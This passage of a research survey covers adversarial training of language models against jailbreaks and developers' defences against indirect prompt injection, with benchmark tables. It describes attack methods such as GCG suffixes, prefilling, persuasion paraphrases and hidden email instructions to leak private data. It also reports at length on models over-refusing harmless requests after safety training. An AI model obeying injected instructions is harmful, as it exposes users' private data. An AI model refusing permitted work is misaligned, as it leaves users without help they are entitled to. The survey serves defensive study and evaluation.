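The right proportion also depends on what the model has already learned and on its size. Manacá initially complied with nearly every harmful request, and Menezes and colleagues report that three attempts with DPO had failed to change this in their models. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues started with chat models that already had safety training, so their data only had to strengthen behavior the models had already learned. According to Meta's later report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to reach comparable safety. Keeping both unsafe replies and false refusals low was also harder with smaller models.

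Developers who fine-tune a safe chatbot for another task, such as mathematics, must similarly choose how much safety data to add to preserve its refusals. *GR-SAP* (2026) tested safety shares from 0 to 30 percent and found that 10 percent worked best. For Llama 3 trained on school maths problems, raising the share from 10 to 30 percent increased the harmful-response score on jailbreaks from 0.86 to 8.07 percent.

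*DataRx* (2026) describes similar reversals in some cases with one safety dataset, Aegis, and suggests that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk. Across the three models it tested, greater safety usually came with more over-refusal, but the effect of a given share varied considerably between safety datasets.

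## Language models trained against perturbed internal states

The refusal training described so far used fixed collections of prompts. Developers of image classifiers usually attack the current model at every training step instead. This also works for language models, but searching for new attack text at every step is very slow. Many researchers therefore perturb the model's internal states rather than its input text.

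### Replacing the search for words

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and converts each one into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The best-known automatic attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds tokens to the end of a harmful request and keeps replacing them to make a harmful reply more likely. GCG uses the gradient to pick candidate replacements, but it must still test hundreds of them at each step. R2D2, an early defence that trains on GCG attacks, runs only five GCG steps at a time, and each attack still takes 2,570 passes through the network.

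Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, slightly change every embedding in the prompt instead. They can then follow the gradient, as with pixels, and ten steps take only 20 passes. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), needed about 700 times fewer passes in total than R2D2. Most of the altered embeddings match no real text, but training on them still protects against text attacks. On a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 70 to 5 percent. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses why this works, using a simplified model that learns from examples in its prompt.

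### An objective with two parts

CAT and its successors minimise a loss of this form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x+\delta)\right] + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

Here x is a harmful prompt, y_harm a harmful reply and y_safe a refusal. The attack changes the embeddings by δ to make the harmful reply as likely as possible. Training then makes that reply less likely and the refusal more likely. A model could do well on this part of the loss by refusing everything, so L_retain rewards normal behaviour on a retain set. Xhonneux and colleagues used UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, with seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

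The harmful-reply term has no lower limit. Cutting a reply's probability from 1 percent to 0.01 percent reduces the loss as much as cutting it from 100 percent to 1 percent, although the practical benefit is far smaller. In early experiments, this term tended to dominate training, and models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added thresholds beyond which further reductions hardly lower the loss.

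They also developed CAPO, a variant that needs no retain set. It minimises

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where h measures how far training has shifted the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful reply, relative to the original model. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, and overshooting it raises the loss. CAPO cut GCG's success rate on the Gemma model from 70 to 17.5 percent. The same training without perturbed embeddings lowered it by only 2.5 points, or one test prompt in 40, so nearly all of the gain came from the attacks.

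### Hidden layers and paraphrases

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to hidden activations, the numbers a model computes between its embeddings and its output. They expected these activations to represent more abstract concepts, so attacking them might better expose the causes of harmful behaviour. Their latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs four layers spread through the network and limits the perturbation at each layer separately. In the jailbreak experiments, they also perturbed the embeddings.

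On Llama3-8B, this method reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, from 48.8 to 6.8 percent. The model still answered 99.8 percent of the harmless requests in the test. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent.

In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model on perturbed plain harmful requests does not prepare it for thoroughly reworded ones. In half of the training batches, their method paraphrases each request with one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. In the other half, it perturbs plain requests. The table shows their results for Llama3-8B. MT-Bench scores the quality of replies in conversation, and the last column gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered.

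| Method | At least one attack succeeded | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0% | 60.8% | 73.3 | 98.0% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 58.0% | 65.7 | 48.4% |
| LAT, released model | 40.0% | 58.3% | 67.3 | 63.6% |
| Paraphrases only | 70.0% | 60.2% | 58.6 | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 25.0% | 59.1% | 55.6 | 40.0% |

MixAT was the most robust method in the table, but it refused 60 percent of the safe XSTest prompts. The perturbations seem to account for most of these refusals, since a model trained on paraphrases alone refused only about 16 percent. The LAT model's refusals of harmless prompts also look far worse here than in the test by Sheshadri and colleagues. That test used harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote to match the style of harmful ones, and it may be easier than XSTest.

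The attacks have to be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues instead built all of them in advance against the original Llama, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25 to 52.5 percent.

Developers can also adjust the balance after training. MixAT leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and stores what it learns in a small adapter, AB, so the final weights are

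$$W = W_0 + \lambda AB$$

Dékány and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1.5 on another model, Zephyr-7B. Values between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of ordinary performance, while values above 1 caused many more false refusals.

### Generating more natural attacks

Even adversarially trained models can comply with a harmful request when a user translates it or puts it in the past tense. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training sets that cover too few of the ways people could phrase such requests. The paper's method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates additional prompts with a diffusion language model. Most chatbots write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere. The researchers fix the start of a harmful reply and have the model fill in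 a prompt that could have led to it.

They generated 1,000 candidate prompts for each harmful behaviour in their training data, tested them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful replies. They then ran CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts, with UltraChat as the retain set.

Hu and colleagues also changed CAT itself. The original retain loss is cross-entropy, which trains the model to imitate the answers in UltraChat. They replaced it with a KL penalty, which Sheshadri and colleagues had also found generally better:

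$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{UltraChat}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

p_θ₀ gives the original model's probabilities, and the penalty grows as the new model's probabilities move away from them. Suppose the original model begins a reply with "Sure" 70 percent of the time and "Certainly" 30 percent of the time, and the UltraChat answer begins with "Certainly". Cross-entropy gives the unchanged model a loss of 1.20 and pushes it towards "Certainly". The KL penalty for the unchanged model is zero, so it doesn't push the model to change.

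A KL penalty can also preserve too much of the original behaviour. When Dékány and colleagues retrained Zephyr-7B using LAT with a KL penalty, the model answered 93.2 percent of safe XSTest prompts, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5 percent of harmful requests. With ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set instead, at least one attack succeeded on 52.5 percent of harmful requests, but the model answered only 38.4 percent of the safe prompts and MMLU accuracy fell from 56.2 to 22.9 percent. They found LAT difficult to tune, so other settings might balance robustness and usefulness better.

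Hu and colleagues also removed the loss thresholds because they found that this improved robustness. They limited the number of attack steps but put no practical limit on the size of the perturbation. They made all these changes to their CAT baseline too, to avoid giving DAT an advantage.

### How distributional training compares

The next table gives the main results. "Inpainting" is an attack that uses prompts from a diffusion model, and the "any attack" column also counts GCG and three other attacks. Circuit breakers is a defence that disrupts the internal states behind harmful replies. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions with an easy and a challenging version.

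| Model and method | Any attack succeeded | Inpainting succeeded | XSTest | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 100% | 98% | 66.0% | 63.8% | 81.5% | 53.0% |
| CAT | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% | 81.0% | 52.0% |
| LAT | 94% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% | 78.4% | 48.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 94% | 92% | 67.2% | 63.6% | 81.5% | 53.3% |
| MixAT with GCG | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% | 82.7% | 51.3% |
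| Generated prompts only | 88% | 23% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 36% | 32% | 46.4% | 63.9% | 81.3% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 99% | 74.8% | 78.9% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| CAT | 93% | 92% | 54.4% | 78.7% | 85.6% | 60.7% |
| MixAT with GCG | 75% | 75% | 38.8% | 77.8% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| DAT | 18% | 14% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 58.4% |

DAT was by far the most robust method overall. Llama trained with DAT answered as many XSTest prompts as Llama trained with CAT, and both answered about 20 percentage points fewer than the original model. Qwen trained with DAT answered 8 points fewer than with CAT and lost 4.6 points on ARC-Easy. Circuit breakers seems to avoid false refusals, but its training data included XSTest. The XSTest scores are comparable only within this table, because Dékány and colleagues reported 98 percent for the same original Llama model.

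DAT's advantage over MixAT comes almost entirely from its results against inpainting, the attack most similar to DAT's training prompts. The four other attacks together succeeded on between 8 and 18 of the 100 test behaviours against the DAT version of Llama, and on between 4 and 10 against the MixAT version. On Qwen, the two methods resisted those four attacks about equally well. Inpainting is still a useful test, since its prompts are natural text and often work on several models.

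The model trained without perturbations (the "generated prompts only" row) resisted inpainting but remained vulnerable to best-of-N, which tries 1,000 randomly altered versions of each request and succeeded on 88 percent of behaviours. Adding perturbations reduced that to zero. It also lowered the share of XSTest prompts answered from 53.6 to 46.4 percent, while MMLU accuracy fell by only half a point.

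Training on more generated prompts improved robustness without a visible loss of compliance. Going from 1 to 16 prompts per behaviour lowered inpainting success on Llama from 54 to 22 percent, while XSTest compliance stayed around 40 percent. More effective prompts also helped. At equal compliance, training on the 16 most effective candidates per behaviour stopped inpainting for 78 percent of behaviours, compared with 39 percent for the 16 least effective.

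Hu and colleagues varied the KL weight and the number of attack steps to plot tradeoff curves for Llama. DAT was more robust than CAT and MixAT at every level of XSTest compliance, but the curves measure robustness only against inpainting.

They also prove that training on generated prompts can approximate training on all natural harmful prompts. If the loss always lies between −M and M, and the generated prompts differ from natural ones by an average total variation distance of ε, the two average losses differ by at most 2Mε. But without thresholds, the training loss has no such bound, so the theorem does not directly cover the models in the table.

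### Giving the hardest attacks more weight

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the existing attacks but change how much each one counts. CAT averages the adversarial losses equally. Their method, WARDEN, gives example i, with loss L_i, a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)$$

where κ is a constant and λ changes during training. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, they get 12 and 88 percent of the weight when λ + κ = 1, but 45 and 55 percent when λ + κ = 10. This resembles group DRO, which shifts weight towards the group with the highest loss, but WARDEN needs no group labels.

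One version learns λ along with the model, and another solves for the best λ at every step. The table shows selected results. Attack success is the average over four attacks, and the last column covers 40 simple harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story".

| Model and method | Attack success | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 5.0% | 64.9% | 91.4% | 81.1% | 100% |
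| CAT | 6.3% | 64.2% | 90.7% | 79.7% | 100% |
| CAT, WARDEN (learned λ) | 0% | 63.6% | 90.9% | 79.6% | 65% |
| CAT, WARDEN (solved λ) | 4.5% | 64.0% | 90.4% | 79.9% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 58.2% | 86.4% | 74.1% | 97.5% |
| CAPO, WARDEN (solved λ) | 12.1% | 56.5% | 83.9% | 71.8% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 51.5% | 80.9% | 65.3% | 97.5% |
| CAPO, WARDEN (solved λ) | 20.6% | 52.4% | 81.8% | 67.0% | 95% |

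On Mistral, WARDEN halved attack success with almost no increase in refusals. On Zephyr, the same version nearly halved attack success, but the model refused more than half of the simple harmless requests. On Llama, the learned version stopped every attack but refused 35 percent of those requests. The Llama comparison has a weak baseline because the retrained CAT model was no safer than the original.

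Zhang and colleagues also average the four measures of ordinary performance. Three of them test knowledge or reasoning, so the 35-point fall in the share of harmless requests Llama answers lowers its average by only about 9 points.

### Why knowledge tests miss refusals

Xhonneux and colleagues explain that the standard versions of MMLU and ARC hide refusals. These versions omit the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. A model trained to refuse in conversations may behave differently without it. ARC also compares only the probabilities of the listed answers, so a refusal cannot affect the score.

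R2D2 scored 61.7 percent on MMLU but answered only 42.5 percent of the 40 simple harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a command to give bomb-making instructions but answered the polite version. The harmful training prompts were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse that phrasing.

With the chat template added to MMLU, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions, or about 5 percent. This test reveals only part of the refusal problem, because exam questions look little like the commands in R2D2's training data.

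*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports an even larger gap for a CAT version of Llama3-8B. The model's average accuracy on six knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 61.2 to 62.1 percent, but the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered fell from 98 to 18 percent. It also refused 15 percent of ordinary instructions, up from about 1 percent before training.

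Their own method repeatedly finds a direction in the model's activations that produces refusal, removes it along with all earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them. It also applies a KL penalty on ordinary instructions and some XSTest prompts. On Gemma2-2B, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless prompts answered from 40.8 to 94.5 percent. Attack success rose from 0.1 to 1.8 percent, and average test accuracy rose only from 60.0 to 60.5 percent. Test accuracy alone would therefore have given a developer choosing the weight almost no sign of how many harmless requests the model was refusing.

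Refusal tests can also miss damage. After Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with the KL version of LAT, the model still answered most safe XSTest prompts, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 81.0 to 50.3 percent. The loss didn't show up on MMLU, another knowledge test, where the model scored 55.4 percent, less than a point below the original.

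## Deployed assistants and agents: the costs developers report

Assistants that read email or web pages for their users are open to indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger plants instructions in the text the assistant reads. For example, an assistant summarising unread email might find a message with instructions to forward private mail to an attacker. Because the user is the victim here, and not the attacker as in a jailbreak, refusing to help is also a failure. The assistant should ignore the stranger's instructions and still write the summary.

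### Gemini: training on hidden instructions

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind prepared Gemini 2.5 for such attacks:

1. Create many realistic conversations in which the model uses tools such as email, and include invented private data such as passport numbers.
2. Use automated attacks to generate thousands of hidden instructions that work on the model, and insert them into the conversations.
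3. For each successful attack, add a warning to the prompt that tells the model not to reveal private information, and collect its new reply.
4. Keep only replies that ignore the hidden instruction and carry out the user's request.
5. Fine-tune the model on the attacked conversations and these replies.

Two features of this process should limit the harm to ordinary performance. A plain refusal fails the check in step 4, so the model never learns to refuse the whole task. The replies also stay close to what the model would normally write, which Shi and colleagues intended to protect quality. López-Ávila and colleagues similarly found that Qwen refused fewer harmless prompts after training on its own answers. Google DeepMind also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need replies prepared in advance.

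The table shows how often three automated attacks made each model send out a passport number. Shi and colleagues tuned the attacks separately for each model. The training data covered the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
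| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, attack success fell from 89 to 42 percent. The protection carried over to the calendar tool against two of the attacks, but TAP still nearly always succeeded there. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly offset the training, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. The comparison can't separate these effects, since the two models differ in much more than adversarial training.

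Testing only with old attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look far better. Shi and colleagues also tested both models on 1,799 prompts with attacks tuned to Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent on Gemini 2.5.

The evidence on general ability is thinner. Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training doesn't always make models worse, and that with enough effort developers can avoid any noticeable loss on other tasks. They note that an adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote on models' answers, and that this put it level with other top models. But that is the score of one finished model, which might have scored higher or lower without the adversarial data. LMArena would also be unlikely to reveal a narrow loss, such as the model becoming less likely to act on a colleague's legitimate request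 in an email.

The warning from step 3 protected the calendar tool better than the training did. When Shi and colleagues left it in the prompt, TAP succeeded only 10.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 percent against Gemini 2.5. The warning has a drawback, because some users want an assistant to pass private details to someone they trust. A filter that rejects improbable-looking text gave almost no protection. With its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless text, the best attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

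### OpenAI: ranking instructions by source

OpenAI trains its models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares earlier language models to a computer that gives every program, including a stranger's, full control. It proposes that a model should follow the instruction from the higher-priority source when two conflict.

To preserve ordinary performance, a model should set aside a lower-ranked instruction only when it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If a developer tells a cooking assistant to discuss only food and a user asks for a soup recipe in Spanish, the assistant should provide the recipe in Spanish, because the two requests are compatible even though the user ranks below the developer. A model trained only on conflicts could learn to ignore lower-ranked instructions even when nothing conflicts. Li and colleagues studied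 prompt-injection defences with a similar problem, in which models learned to reject whatever came last.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced a newer training dataset, IH-Challenge. According to The Decoder, the 2024 version used GPT-3.5 Turbo, had three levels of priority and had language models judge the replies. IH-Challenge has four levels (system, developer, user and tool, in order of priority) and grades replies with short Python scripts.

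OpenAI designed the dataset partly to stop models from learning to refuse too much. It also wanted to distinguish a model that ranks instructions wrongly from one that can't carry them out. Simple tasks graded by scripts can help with both. For example, if a developer bans the word "blue" and a user asks for a three-line poem about the sea, a script can check that the poem has three lines and doesn't contain the word. A refusal avoids the word but fails the line count, so it earns no reward.

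OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini on IH-Challenge, generating new adversarial examples during training. The model's average score on 16 tests of instruction ranking rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent, while its helpfulness on general safety tests improved and its other abilities declined only slightly. These figures compare the same model before and after training, so they are better evidence of the training's effect than Google's comparison of two generations of Gemini. The model also reached the top score on an internal prompt-injection test, but that test used fixed attacks, and fixed attacks had greatly overstated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

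OpenAI says in its GPT-5 documentation that training a model either to help fully or to refuse works badly when the user's intent is unclear, especially in biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe even if a detailed one is not. It therefore trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions" instead, which help as much as is safe. These partial answers make over-refusal harder to measure, because a reply can omit something the user legitimately needed without looking like a refusal.

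### Anthropic: robustness in a separate filter

Anthropic puts part of its protection against jailbreaks outside the chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one that checks the user's input and another that checks the chatbot's output as it is generated. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permissible content. It added many harmless inputs and outputs to limit false alarms, much as other developers add general instructions to refusal training.

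With this design, the chatbot doesn't have to change, so any answer that passes the filters is as good as before. The drawbacks for ordinary users are that the filters block some harmless requests and take extra computation to run.

Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduce both costs in a later version. Their main filter reads each reply together with the conversation, because text that looks harmless alone may be harmful as an answer to a particular question. To save computation, a cheap first stage checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive second stage. The average cost of checking an exchange is then

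$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of exchanges that reach the second. If the first stage cost 0.5 percent as much as the second and passed on 2 percent of exchanges, the average would be 2.5 percent of c₂, a fortyfold saving. A false alarm in the first stage therefore costs only some computation, since the second stage can still let the exchange through. An attack that the first stage misses, however, never reaches the second.

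Perez and Sharma also use linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations. The chatbot produces these activations anyway, so the probes add very little computation. The complete system uses a fortieth of the computation of their baseline, which runs the conversation-reading filter on everything. That figure doesn't measure how much computation the filters add to running the chatbot.

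The system refused 0.05 percent of production traffic, less than the previous generation did. But the refusals probably fall mostly on users who ask about sensitive subjects. If biology questions made up 1 percent of traffic and accounted for all the refusals, 5 percent of them would be refused. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is a demanding standard for the attacker, since a jailbreak that answered only seven of the questions would not meet it.

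### What the filters cost users of Claude Fable

Anthropic now sells the same model in two forms. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has extra filters for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos is for vetted users and has looser filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newest versions.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests that the filters flag on most interfaces. A false alarm therefore usually gives the user a weaker answer instead of none. The filters triggered consistently in Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

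Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, though still more than Claude Opus 5. In a test with an automated attacker that adapted to the filters, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Part of the drop in blocked tasks came from a change in Anthropic's rules. Fable 5.1 lets users search source code for security flaws, which Fable 5 blocked, but still blocks searches of compiled programs because attackers use them more. It isn't clear how much of the drop came from filters that better distinguish harmful from harmless work.

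### Refusals of harmless requests

Anthropic's system card also reports how often the models refuse with the extra filters switched off. In one test, the models worked as coding agents and were given 61 malicious requests and 61 that were harmless or had both good and bad uses. Each request ran ten times.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
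| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Opus 5 helped most often with permitted requests and refused the fewest malicious ones, but the differences in the last column are too small to establish a trade-off. A model that failed one permitted request on all ten runs and completed everything else would score 98.4 percent. The permitted requests included running network scans and analysing security test results, which Fable's filters might block even if the model would have helped. The figures therefore understate what a Fable user could lose.

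Mythos 5.1 refused none of 300 harmless questions about elections and 99.67 percent of 300 harmful ones. Its true refusal rate on harmless election questions could still be about 1 percent, given the sample size. On a larger set of political prompts, Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1 percent and Mythos 5 refused 5.1 percent. Across its standard safety tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

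Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives the results of automated safety tests as changes from Gemini 3.6 Flash. It describes the two models as similar, with few unjustified refusals. These changes show whether the newer model is worse than the older one, but a reader can't compare them with Anthropic's percentages without knowing the starting rate.

### Prompt injection results

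Anthropic publishes prompt-injection figures for several kinds of agent. According to The Decoder, attackers in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded within 15 attempts in 5.5 percent of cases against Opus 4.8, 2.8 percent against Fable 5, 2.6 percent against Mythos 5 and 2.0 percent against Opus 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a gap of 0.2 points probably means little. When Opus 5 controlled a web browser, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but the true success rate could still be about 2 percent.

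Anthropic says Fable 5.1 is its most robust model yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark. Anthropic's tests of the model included the switch to Opus 4.8, so the results measure the filters and both models together.

Attackers succeed much more often when they can try repeatedly. VentureBeat describes a system card from February 2026 in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, the attacker would have succeeded within 25 attempts more than 99 percent of the time. Some situations must therefore be much harder to attack than others, so nobody can calculate the risk of repeated attempts from the single-attempt figure alone.

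The same attack success rate can describe different results. In a test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and counted the share of all attacks that succeeded. A rate of 1 percent could mean one success in every environment, or many successes in a few environments and none elsewhere. Anthropic says a 1 percent rate is still a meaningful risk.

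In its documentation for GPT-5.2, OpenAI says that its two prompt-injection tests came from the same data it used for training, so they don't show how well the model resists new kinds of attack. Google's calendar test is stricter in this respect because the training data didn't include that tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

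These results can't show which company's models are safest, because the tests differ in the attacker, the number of attempts, the tools the agent can use, and whether the company's filters are running.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can repeat some of the tests. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, which also measures how often models refuse political prompts, is open source. OpenAI has released IH-Challenge, so other developers can train their models on it and measure over-refusal before and after.

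Anthropic also brought in outside testers for Fable 5.1's filters. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without obtaining a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In a separate test, Gray Swan's automated attacker drew useful information from the model on only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. These tests measure robustness and give little information about how often the filters block harmless work.

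The figures on ordinary traffic are the hardest to verify. Only Anthropic can see how many real requests or sessions its filters interrupt, or repeat the defensive coding test, which used a sample of customers' work. Similarly, only Google DeepMind could train a second Gemini 2.5 without adversarial data to measure how much the defence reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

The filters can also distort independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when testers used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the company's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log. A tester who didn't search the log could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's and miss the loss of performance the filters caused.
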